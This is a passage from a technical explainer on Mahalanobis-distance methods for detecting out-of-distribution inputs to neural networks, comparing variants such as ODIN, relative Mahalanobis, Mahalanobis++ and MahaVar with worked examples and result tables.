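which moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the confidence, and then score x̂ instead of x. To a first approximation, the confidence rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. The adjustment helps if familiar images gain more than unfamiliar ones. Nothing guarantees that they will. If the features were a linear function of the input, moving an input farther out in the same direction would increase its gradient and so its gain. The case for the adjustment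 is therefore purely experimental. Lee and colleagues adapted the idea from ODIN, a detector by Shiyu Liang and colleagues that adjusts the input to raise the softmax confidence and divides the logits by a temperature.

The second addition uses features from several depths of the network. At the end of each block of layers, the method averages each channel over the image, fits separate centroids and a separate covariance matrix, and computes a score M_ℓ. The final confidence is a weighted sum Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ. A logistic regression finds the weights α_ℓ from images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Early layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the last one did. Each layer has its own input adjustment, so each needs its own gradient computation and another pass through the network.

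The fitted model can also take on new classes without retraining the network. The mean of the new examples becomes a new centroid, and the covariance matrix becomes

S ← (K S + S_new) / (K + 1),

where K is the number of existing classes and S_new is the covariance of the new class. Every class counts equally here, however many examples it has.

Lee and colleagues started with a network trained on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other 50. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on old and new classes as the area under a curve, which was 40.0% for Mahalanobis distance, 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a retrained softmax layer. They limited the softmax layer to the same memory as the Mahalanobis classifier, which by the end left room for only about six stored examples per old class. The comparison is fair for devices with little memory, but it does not show that Mahalanobis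 distance would beat a softmax layer trained on all the data.

### The 2018 results and what they depended on

The best-known result comes from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the share of house numbers that each detector rejected while accepting 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. This share is one minus the FPR at 95%.

| Detector | House numbers caught | AUROC |
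|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with input adjustment | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain score clearly improves on softmax confidence but falls far short of ODIN. Either addition alone puts it ahead of ODIN. The method known as "the Mahalanobis detector" therefore gets much of its lead from additions that have little to do with Gaussian classes.

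Tuning those additions also required examples of the inputs they were supposed to detect. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test. ODIN had the same advantage. Only softmax confidence and the plain score had nothing to tune, so the plain score's 54.5% against softmax confidence's 32.5% is the fairest comparison in the table for someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

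Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the tuning with adversarial versions of the familiar images instead of unfamiliar ones. The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the full method detected with ResNets. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Tuned on unfamiliar data | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
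| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 94.1% |

For CIFAR-100, the method's performance clearly dropped under this tuning, although the paper says it was maintained. The method still beat ODIN, which detected only 12.2% of the images of house numbers, fewer than softmax confidence did.

In a harsher test, Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full method on one OOD dataset and evaluated it on another. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC on LSUN was 0.982 after tuning on LSUN itself, but 0.434 after tuning on house numbers, which is worse than guessing. Tuning on small ImageNet pictures gave 0.984, so a detector can transfer well between similar datasets and fail on a different one. Much of the 2018 performance therefore depended on tuning with data similar to the test data, and more recent methods usually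 avoid tuning on OOD data.

Lee and colleagues also used the score to detect adversarial images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it reached an AUROC of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 0.822 for an earlier detector. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, and Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed several similar detectors with relatively little effort.

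### Why a detector without class labels does as well

The score does not seem to work by modelling each class. Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the class labels and fitted a single Gaussian, with one mean and one covariance matrix, to all the CIFAR-10 training features. The AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.939 with or without the labels. With the input adjustment and several layers, it was 0.991 in both cases.

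Most of this agreement follows from counting dimensions. Whitening the features makes the variance within classes 1 in every direction. The means of ten classes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. In the 503 directions at right angles to that space, every class mean coincides with the overall mean, so both scores add the same amount. The two scores can therefore differ only in the other nine of the 512 directions.

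In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, the classes differ in one of the two directions, and a single Gaussian does badly. It gives (2, −2) a squared distance of 0.87 and (4, 4) a squared distance of 3.86, which reverses the correct order. It also gives the smallest distance to the point halfway between the classes, although no training example lies near it. A detector fitted without labels is therefore safest when there are many more features than classes.

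In further experiments, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the single-Gaussian detector does not need the feature directions that matter most for classification. Using only the nine principal directions of greatest variance in the CIFAR-10 features, logistic regression classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. With the remaining 503, its accuracy was only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Yet those 503 directions alone gave the single-Gaussian detector an AUROC of 0.939, no lower than with all 512. In the version with class labels, the top nine directions alone gave an AUROC of only 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of plain Euclidean distance.

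So the score mostly measures whether an input breaks regularities in the training features, not whether its class is in doubt. One such regularity is two features that always rise and fall together. An unfamiliar image can break it by an amount that is small but still large compared with the usual variation. A deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance in a direction with a variance of 0.01, but only about 0.06 in a direction with a variance of 4.

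Kamoi and Kobayashi inferred that ODIN, which relies on the softmax, should detect different inputs from the Mahalanobis score, so they added ODIN's score to the logistic regression. This usually helped. After tuning on images of house numbers, the addition raised the AUROC of the single-Gaussian detector for the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 0.894 to 0.964 on small ImageNet pictures. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it lowered the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.700.

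Later work supports the finding about low-variance directions for some networks but not all. *MaRS* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs deviated more in these directions, relative to the normal variation, by a factor of 1.64. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the score for many pretrained image models, using only the first or only the last principal directions. One vision transformer detected unfamiliar images best with mainly the low-variance directions, while some other models needed only a few high-variance directions.

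### Estimating and inverting the covariance matrix

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate, and inverting the matrix magnifies any error in them. If the true variance in a direction is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.0001, that direction adds 100 on average to a familiar input's squared distance instead of 1. Even with enough data to invert the matrix, the usual estimate gets these small variances wrong, according to *Covariance estimation* in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library.

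A covariance matrix estimated from n examples has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions, so it has no inverse when there are fewer examples than features. Programs then often use a pseudoinverse, which leaves out every direction with zero estimated variance. The detector therefore ignores any deviation in those directions.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much the covariance estimate matters for chatbots, which need to notice requests they don't support. They trained a language model with 768 features on five examples of each type of request, 60 in total. With a covariance matrix estimated from those 60 examples, the detector had to ignore at least 709 of the 768 directions in feature space and reached an AUROC of 0.850. When they kept the same network but estimated the matrix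 from 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 0.989, which shows that the covariance estimate, rather than the features, had been limiting the detector. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples.

The standard remedy for scarce data is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

S_α = (1 − α) S + α v I,

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. In the two-dimensional example v is 5, so α = 0.1 changes the variances from 9 and 1 to 8.6 and 1.4. The squared distances become 3.72 for (4, 4) and 5.71 for (2, −2), which keeps the right order. At α = 0.25 both are 4, and with more shrinkage the order flips to the Euclidean one.

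The next table shows the AUROC that Talur and colleagues found with five examples per type of request. The diagonal version keeps each feature's variance but sets all correlations to zero.

| Dataset | Examples | Plain estimate | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 types | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
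| ROSTD, all types | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

Without shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score was much worse than softmax confidence on the first three datasets, but with shrinkage it was slightly better. The diagonal version did about as well as the version with shrinkage, so correlations between features added almost nothing with this little data. At 1,500 examples, roughly twice the number of features, the plain estimate did as well as the one with shrinkage.

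Users can have the Ledoit–Wolf method calculate α from the training features instead of picking it by hand. The method tries to minimize the average squared error in the covariance matrix. This goal differs slightly from optimizing detection, but on these datasets the method performed almost identically to α = 0.1. With either version, outliers in the training data can distort the whole matrix. To guard against them, scikit-learn offers an estimator that first searches for a subset of examples without outliers.

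Another option is to drop the directions of least variance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) does this for large pretrained image models not fine-tuned for the task. It keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. This beat both plain Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. With one model trained on matched images and text, AUROC on far OOD inputs for ImageNet rose from 0.828 to 0.906, though many other gains were below 0.01.

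This may be consistent with Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the signal in low-variance directions. Their 503 directions still held about 30% of the variance, whereas Bolluyt and Comaniciu discard only the last 1% or 5%. The useful directions may well lie between the few that separate the classes and the many that contain mostly noise. The networks also differ, since Kamoi and Kobayashi used one trained on the classes it had to recognise.

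Mahalanobis scoring needs little computation or memory. Fitting takes one pass over the training data and no gradients. Bolluyt and Comaniciu needed 2 to 6 megabytes per dataset to store the centroids and the inverse covariance matrix for 512 to 768 features. With 2,048 features, whitening an input takes about 4 million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of what a ResNet-50 uses to produce the features. Sharing one matrix across classes also avoids the overhead that kept DUQ, which has a separate matrix for each class, from scaling to ImageNet.

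### Setting the threshold in practice

An otherwise good score can work poorly if all inputs share a single rejection threshold. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for drug damage in microscope images of mouse liver. They fine-tuned a DINOv2 model to label each pixel as healthy or as one of several known kinds of damage, and used Mahalanobis distance to flag anything else. Because typical distances varied so much between classes, the team gave each class its own threshold. They chose the method partly because nearest-neighbour detectors and ensembles needed too much graphics memory for such large images.

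The system labelled 0.16% of abnormal tissue as healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue as abnormal. Abnormal tissue counted as detected even if the system named the wrong kind of abnormality, and both error rates depend on the pixel classifier as well as the distances. Graf and colleagues left two kinds of abnormality out of training, and the system flagged 89.4% of this tissue as unknown.

Distances can also vary with factors other than class. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) applies the score to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. On the PASCAL-VOC dataset, the standard Mahalanobis score barely beat guessing, with AUROCs of 0.580 and 0.554 on two sets of unfamiliar objects. The paper's method, PLUM, takes features from an earlier layer, rescales them to unit length and uses Ledoit–Wolf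 shrinkage. With one threshold for all boxes, these steps still gave an average AUROC of only 0.742, because distances depend on the size of a box and on whether the edge of the image cuts it off. A threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar boxes rejected almost none in some groups of boxes and 20% in another.

PLUM therefore compares each box only with familiar boxes of similar size and position. If the new box's group contains n reference boxes, and r of them have a confidence no higher than the new box's, the new box's rank is (r + 1) / (n + 1). With 999 reference boxes and r = 9, the rank is 0.01. Rejecting every box with a rank of 0.05 or less should reject at most 5% of familiar boxes in each group, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the reference boxes are statistically interchangeable with new ones. That may not hold for PLUM, because its reference boxes come from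 the detector's training images, and the measured rejection rate for familiar boxes reached 7.5% in one group.

A further correction for box size within each group raised the average AUROC to 0.930. Some of that performance depended little on the objects. When Lee, Park and Kang scored empty background boxes from one of the two unfamiliar datasets, PLUM still separated them from PASCAL-VOC backgrounds with an AUROC of 0.735.

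## Why does the Mahalanobis score work on some networks and fail on others?

The same Mahalanobis detector can perform very differently on two equally accurate networks. Much of the difference comes from how the score adds up evidence over hundreds of directions, and from how badly real features fit the Gaussian model it assumes.

### How uninformative directions drown the signal

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of y_i² / λ_i over the principal directions, where y_i is the input's deviation along direction i and λ_i is the variance in that direction. Each term averages 1 for familiar inputs, so with 1,024 Gaussian features the sum averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1024), or about 45. An unfamiliar input stands out only if its sum exceeds 1,024 by clearly more than 45.

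Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, blame this for the score's poor results on near-OOD inputs. They simulated two classes with centroids at +1 and −1 along the first of 1,024 directions, and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The unfamiliar inputs were centred at +3 and −3 along the first direction and had the same distribution as the familiar ones in the other 1,023.

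A point at +3 is eight standard deviations from the nearest centroid, so the first direction alone would be enough to detect it. But that deviation adds only 64 to the squared distance, about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the sum over all 1,024 directions. If we treat the sums as roughly Gaussian, the AUROC should be about 0.83, and Ren and colleagues measured 0.831. With 100 directions, the same calculation gives 0.99.

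A similar pattern appeared in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of other classes. The unfamiliar images had clearly larger terms than familiar images in the 120 directions of greatest variance, but terms of about the same size in the remaining directions. Summing the terms over all directions gave an AUROC of only 0.749.

### Subtracting a background distance

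Their remedy is relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, with mean μ_0 and covariance matrix S_0. The relative distance to class k is

r_k = m_k − m_0, with m_0 = (f − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (f − μ_0),

and the confidence is the negative of the smallest r_k. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are identical and their terms cancel. In the simulation this removes the 1,023 uninformative directions, and the AUROC rises to 1.

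The table shows the AUROC on real data. The pretrained networks had no classifier before fine-tuning, so they have no softmax confidence.

| Test | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA of unfamiliar bacteria | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
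| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Pretrained vision transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | The same, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Unsupported chatbot requests | Pretrained language model | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
| Unsupported chatbot requests | The same, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The subtraction helped most on pretrained features that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning removed most of the benefit, and Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because it deletes features unrelated to the classes. On the networks trained from scratch, the relative score beat plain softmax confidence by only 0.004 to 0.025.

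The plain score was also unstable in the DNA test. Its AUROC reached 0.662 early in training and then fell to 0.531, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy.

### What the subtraction cancels

The cancellation has a price, which follows from the way the two covariance matrices are related. The overall covariance is S_0 = S + B, where S is the shared covariance within classes and B is the covariance of the centroids, weighted by class size. Now whiten the features with S, so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction, and measure positions from the overall mean. Split the input's position into a part a, inside the space that the centroids span, and a part b at right angles to it. If c_k is the position of centroid k, then

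m_k = ‖a − c_k‖² + ‖b‖²,

m_0 = aᵀ(I + B̃)⁻¹a + ‖b‖²,

where B̃ is the whitened version of B. The centroids add no variance outside their own span, so ‖b‖² is the same in both lines and disappears from the difference. An input can therefore move any distance at right angles to the span without changing its relative score. The plain score has no such blind spot.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, class A has its centroid at (0, 0), class B at (10, 0), and both have the same tilted spread. After whitening, the direction perpendicular to the line between the centroids corresponds to (4, 5) in the original coordinates. The point (40, 50) lies in this direction from A's centroid. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from A is 500, but its relative distance is −0.93, the same as at A's centroid. Every training example has a squared distance of only 2 from its own centroid, yet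 the one at (1, −1) has a relative distance of 1.42, so the relative score ranks the remote point as more familiar than this training example.

Ten centroids span at most nine dimensions, so with 512 features, at least 503 directions have no effect on the relative score. The score would therefore lose most or all of the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found in the 503 low-variance directions of their CIFAR-10 network. With more classes than features, every direction can contribute, but many can still contribute very little. If the centroids' variance along a whitened direction is t times the variance within classes, the squared term far from the data is multiplied by t / (1 + t), which leaves about 1% of it when t = 0.01.

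In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested both scores on 44 ImageNet models, and their ResNet results fit this analysis. On a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, the relative score lowered the false-positive rate (at a 95% true-positive rate) from 75.5% to 64.6% on near images but raised it from 32.2% to 61.2% on far images. Two deeper ResNets showed the same pattern. On most of the other networks, the two scores were within a few points of each other on far images, so the blind spot does not always matter in practice.

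### Feature vectors of very different lengths

Müller and Hein trace other failures to the lengths of the feature vectors. In many dimensions, vectors drawn from the same Gaussian have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the average length is about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

In SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predict, both within classes and between them. The deviations from the class centroids also had heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations were much more common than in a Gaussian.

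The classes did not share one covariance matrix either. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions and classes. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, or a typical difference of about 50%. For a vision transformer trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, it was only 0.05, or about 22%.

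The plain score detected OOD images better on the model whose features fit its assumptions better. NINCO is a set of near-OOD images that researchers checked to exclude ImageNet objects. On it, the score had a false positive rate of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the augreg transformer, even though the augreg model was less accurate at classification (84.5%).

The architecture doesn't explain the difference. A third network had the same design as the augreg transformer and started from the same pretrained weights, but its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different augmentations. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.1%, while its FPR on NINCO was 69.8%. Müller and Hein do not explain why the original recipe produces features that suit the Mahalanobis score so well.

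### Why a plain black image can pass as familiar

A black image activates a network's filters weakly, so its feature vector is often short. A short vector can get a good Mahalanobis score, so a detector that uses this score may fail to reject the image.

In a network with 1,024 features, a typical familiar input has a squared distance of about 1,024 from its own centroid, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs lies near 1,100. The squared distance from the zero vector to centroid k is μ_kᵀS⁻¹μ_k. If this is below 1,100 for at least one class, the detector accepts the zero vector. In many dimensions, almost no training examples lie near the centre of a Gaussian cloud, because small deviations in hundreds of directions add up. The score is still best at the centre, so the detector accepts a large, nearly empty region around each centroid, and the zero vector can fall inside one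 of these regions.

Müller and Hein tested this in SwinV2-B by multiplying the features of unfamiliar images by a constant. The detector rejected every image when they doubled the features, and accepted every image when they halved the features or set them to zero.

A linear softmax layer usually does the opposite, because short feature vectors lower its confidence. However, Müller and Hein found that natural unfamiliar images often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, while synthetic noise tended to have shorter ones.

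This explains why the score can fail on images that look easy to reject. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 types of synthetic image, such as noise and single colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain score failed 5 of the 17 tests with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pretrained on images and captions (CLIP).

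### Scaling features to unit length

The proposed fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the centroids, the covariance matrix and the distances. It needs no new training and has no settings to tune. With this change, all three networks passed all 17 noise tests. The variance mismatch for SwinV2-B fell from 0.26 to 0.12, while the augreg transformer's stayed at 0.05.

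The table shows the FPR at 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets, for some of the 44 models. "Both" means the relative score on unit-length features.

| Network | Accuracy | Plain | Relative | Unit length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 30.8% | 28.3% | 31.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg with other fine-tuning | 85.1% | 54.2% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 39.1% |
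| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 38.9% |

Scaling features to unit length improved the plain score on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions are augreg transformers, whose feature lengths already varied little. The third is the ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near images but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far images. The length of the feature vector probably helped to identify far images on this network, and scaling removed that information.

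Discarding the features' length also changes how the score behaves far from the data. The feature vectors (3, 4) and (3000, 4000) both become (0.6, 0.8), so they get the same score, as does every other point on that ray from the origin. The plain squared distance grows without limit as the features move out along the ray. After scaling to unit length, the squared distance can't exceed 4/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest variance of the scaled features in any direction, because two points within a unit ball are at most 2 apart.

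With a ReLU feature extractor, the direction of the features approaches a limit as an input moves far out along a ray, and so does the score. If that direction matches a class centroid, the detector accepts the input at any distance. Mahalanobis++ therefore loses the unlimited fall in confidence that made distances attractive. On the natural images in these tests, the better Gaussian fit usually mattered more than this loss.

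### Can the training features predict success?

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the familiar data that predict how well the score will work. They found that the product of two numbers tracks the false positive rate across networks, and that lower products go with better detection.

- The local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the features vary in within a small neighbourhood. It comes from the distances between each training example and its 50 nearest neighbours.
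- The spectral slope describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the sorted variances. A slope of −0.01 means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before.

The slope matters because the squared distance can be written as

m = ‖δ‖² Σ_i p_i / λ_i,

where δ is the deviation from the centroid and p_i is the share of its squared length that lies in direction i. If the variances differ greatly, two familiar inputs at the same Euclidean distance can get very different scores, depending on where their deviations point. The more the familiar scores spread out, the looser the threshold has to be to accept 95% of them.

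Janiak and colleagues also made the scaling adjustable. They replace the feature vector f with f / ‖f‖^β, which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖f‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives them unit length. With β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 100 become 2 and 10, so the lengths still differ, but by less.

β can be chosen without any OOD examples by computing the product of dimension and slope for values of β from −2 to 2 and looking for a turning point in the curve. Over twelve networks, the average FPR was 37.2% for the plain score, 36.0% for unit length and 35.3% for the chosen β. The average gain is small, but on one vision transformer, unit length raised the FPR from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%.

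The theory behind the rule is weaker than its results. Across networks, a smaller product is associated with better detection, but within a network the rule usually picks the β that makes the product largest. Janiak and colleagues note that the two relationships need not agree. They also fitted a formula to predict how much the familiar scores vary as β changes. Even with coefficients fitted separately to each network, the formula's predictions had a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the actual variation.

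The choice of β also determines how the score behaves far from the data. When β is below 1, the squared distance along a ray grows like r^(2(1−β)), so with a value such as 0.5, confidence still falls without limit, but more slowly. When β is above 1, longer feature vectors become shorter than the others after scaling, and the most remote features end up near the origin. A very long feature vector can then be scored as familiar for the same reason that a black image is under the plain score.

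### Using the distances to all the classes

The scores so far take only the best value over the classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the rest. Their confidence, computed on unit-length features, is

−min_k m_k + α Var_k(m_k),

where Var_k is the variance of the squared distances across classes and α is a positive weight. A familiar input tends to be close to one centroid and far from all the others, which makes the variance high. If one of K squared distances is smaller than the others by Δ, and the others are equal, the variance is Δ²(K − 1)/K². With ten classes, a gap of 10 gives 9, while a gap of 5 gives only 2.25.

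Deviations at right angles to the span of the centroids add the same amount to every m_k, so they don't affect the variance directly. They affect it indirectly, because a vector of fixed length that lies mostly outside the span has only a small component inside it. For Euclidean distances and perfectly symmetrical classes, Kim and Yoon prove that if the features of familiar inputs lie entirely within the span, those inputs have at least as much variance as any unfamiliar one. Real features don't meet this condition, but in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes, the feature vectors of familiar images had, on average, a larger share of their squared length inside the span than those of unfamiliar ones.

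Scaling features to unit length also keeps the confidence from growing without limit far from the data, because it bounds both terms of the score. In the earlier example with one unscaled feature, centroids at +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the variance of the squared distances to the two centroids is 4f², which can outgrow the distance term. With α = 0.3, the confidence is 1.2 at f = 1 and 2,199 at f = 100.

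The variance term lowered the FPR on ImageNet from 47.4% to 44.7% and raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886, averaged over three networks. The AUROC gain was about 0.012 for a ResNet-50 and a Swin-B, but 0.003 for a ViT-B, which has only 768 features for 1,000 classes. Variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.599.

Kim and Yoon tuned α on validation images that included unfamiliar ones from the same source as one of the five test sets, whereas Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune. The gain may not depend on this advantage, because on the ResNet-50 a version that replaces α with a ratio had an FPR of 40.0%, compared with 41.3% for the tuned version.

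### How do these scores compare with other detectors?

The two ImageNet studies used the same five OOD datasets, so their results are easy to compare. The table gives the average FPR at 95%. The levels differ between the columns because the networks differ. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside their main subspace. NNGuide weights a logit-based score by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples.

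| Detector | Müller and Hein, 44 models | Kim and Yoon, 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 66.4% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 48.9% | 63.1% |
| NNGuide | 44.8% | 56.2% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | – | 44.7% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best method on 30 of the 44 models. Its lead over ViM is large on average but small on some of the strongest networks. On EVA02-L, the most accurate of the 44, the FPR was 17.7% for Mahalanobis++ and 18.0% for ViM.

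The performance of other detectors varies even more between networks. ASH-S, which removes small activations and rescales the rest, was one of the two best methods on Kim and Yoon's ResNet-50. On their two transformers, its AUROC was 0.232 and 0.227, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Results differ on smaller datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, using four datasets of small images and three training methods. They used a separate image model to sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups. Their main measure counts errors among the accepted inputs as a detector accepts more of them, and treats any accepted OOD input as an error.

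On the convolutional networks, scores based on the logits did best on near inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the inputs got farther away. On the transformers, the best methods for middle and far inputs were mostly those that measure how badly a low-dimensional model reconstructs the features.

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers, but it rarely reached the leading group. On ImageNet, however, it was the best single score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while the plain version was best in 6%. Kim and Yoon got a better result for it on small images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC of 0.828 was second only to MahaVar, while the plain score reached 0.669 and softmax confidence 0.787. These results come from different networks and measures,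 so the ranking on small images remains unsettled.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a model to recommend detectors from eight measurements of a classifier's training features and output weights, which describe how tightly and symmetrically the classes cluster. The recommendations carried over from one type of convolutional network to another and beat every fixed choice of detector in most tests. But on 47 ImageNet models, they did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length.

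### Do low-variance directions help or hurt?

Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers mainly through the directions in which the CIFAR-10 features vary least. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and found the opposite. When they added directions in order of decreasing variance, the AUROC peaked at 0.797 with 76 directions and then fell. Detection also got worse when they left out the high-variance directions.

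Later results are mixed. The results in *MaRS* agree with Kamoi and Kobayashi, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier improved the plain Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons by removing low-variance directions from the features of convolutional networks.

The Mahalanobis score can work or fail because each added direction brings noise as well as signal. If 120 high-variance directions each add 0.2 more to the squared distance of an unfamiliar input than to that of a familiar one, the total gap is 24. The standard deviation of the sum is √(2 × 120), or about 15.5, so the gap is 1.55 standard deviations. Adding 500 low-variance directions raises the standard deviation to 35.2.

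| Average extra distance per low-variance direction | Total gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 0.97 |
| 0.06 | 54 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 2.10 |

In this example, the low-variance directions help if each contributes more than about 0.06, which is less than a third of what each high-variance direction contributes. Below that threshold they hurt, even though they still contain some signal. Heavy tails would add noise and raise the threshold.

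This suggests why the type of OOD input matters. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in colour, texture and layout, so they can break many small regularities at once. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of photograph, so an image from one probably shares most of the other's regularities and differs mainly in the directions that distinguish objects.

The network matters too, since Janiak and colleagues found both patterns among their models. Every whitened direction contributes an average of 1 to the squared distance for familiar inputs, so familiar data alone can't show where unfamiliar inputs will differ, and each method has to rely on an assumption. Relative Mahalanobis distance is based on the assumption that they will differ in the directions that separate the known classes. Dropping low-variance directions relies on them differing in the directions with the most variance.

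## What happens when the network maps an unfamiliar input near a centroid?

A distance-based output layer accepts any input whose features lie close enough to a centroid. If the feature extractor gives a picture of a shirt the same features as a typical handwritten 7, the layer confidently predicts a 7. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this effect feature collapse in 2020. It is probably a common cause of failure, since Pearce and colleagues attributed more lost AUROC to it than to confident extrapolation and class overlap combined.

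### When do distant inputs have distant features?

As explained earlier, the features of a ReLU extractor equal αVx + a far enough along a ray αx. Their distance to centroid k is then at least

α‖Vx‖ − ‖a − μ_k‖.

This grows without limit unless Vx is zero.

For a random direction x, Vx is rarely exactly zero unless V is zero, but ‖Vx‖ can be very small. Suppose the network shrinks all movement in some direction by a factor of 100. An input then has to move 1,000 units to shift its features by 10. Two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55 units apart, and moving that far would shift the features by only 0.55. For images, a nearly flat direction is therefore about as harmful as a completely flat one.

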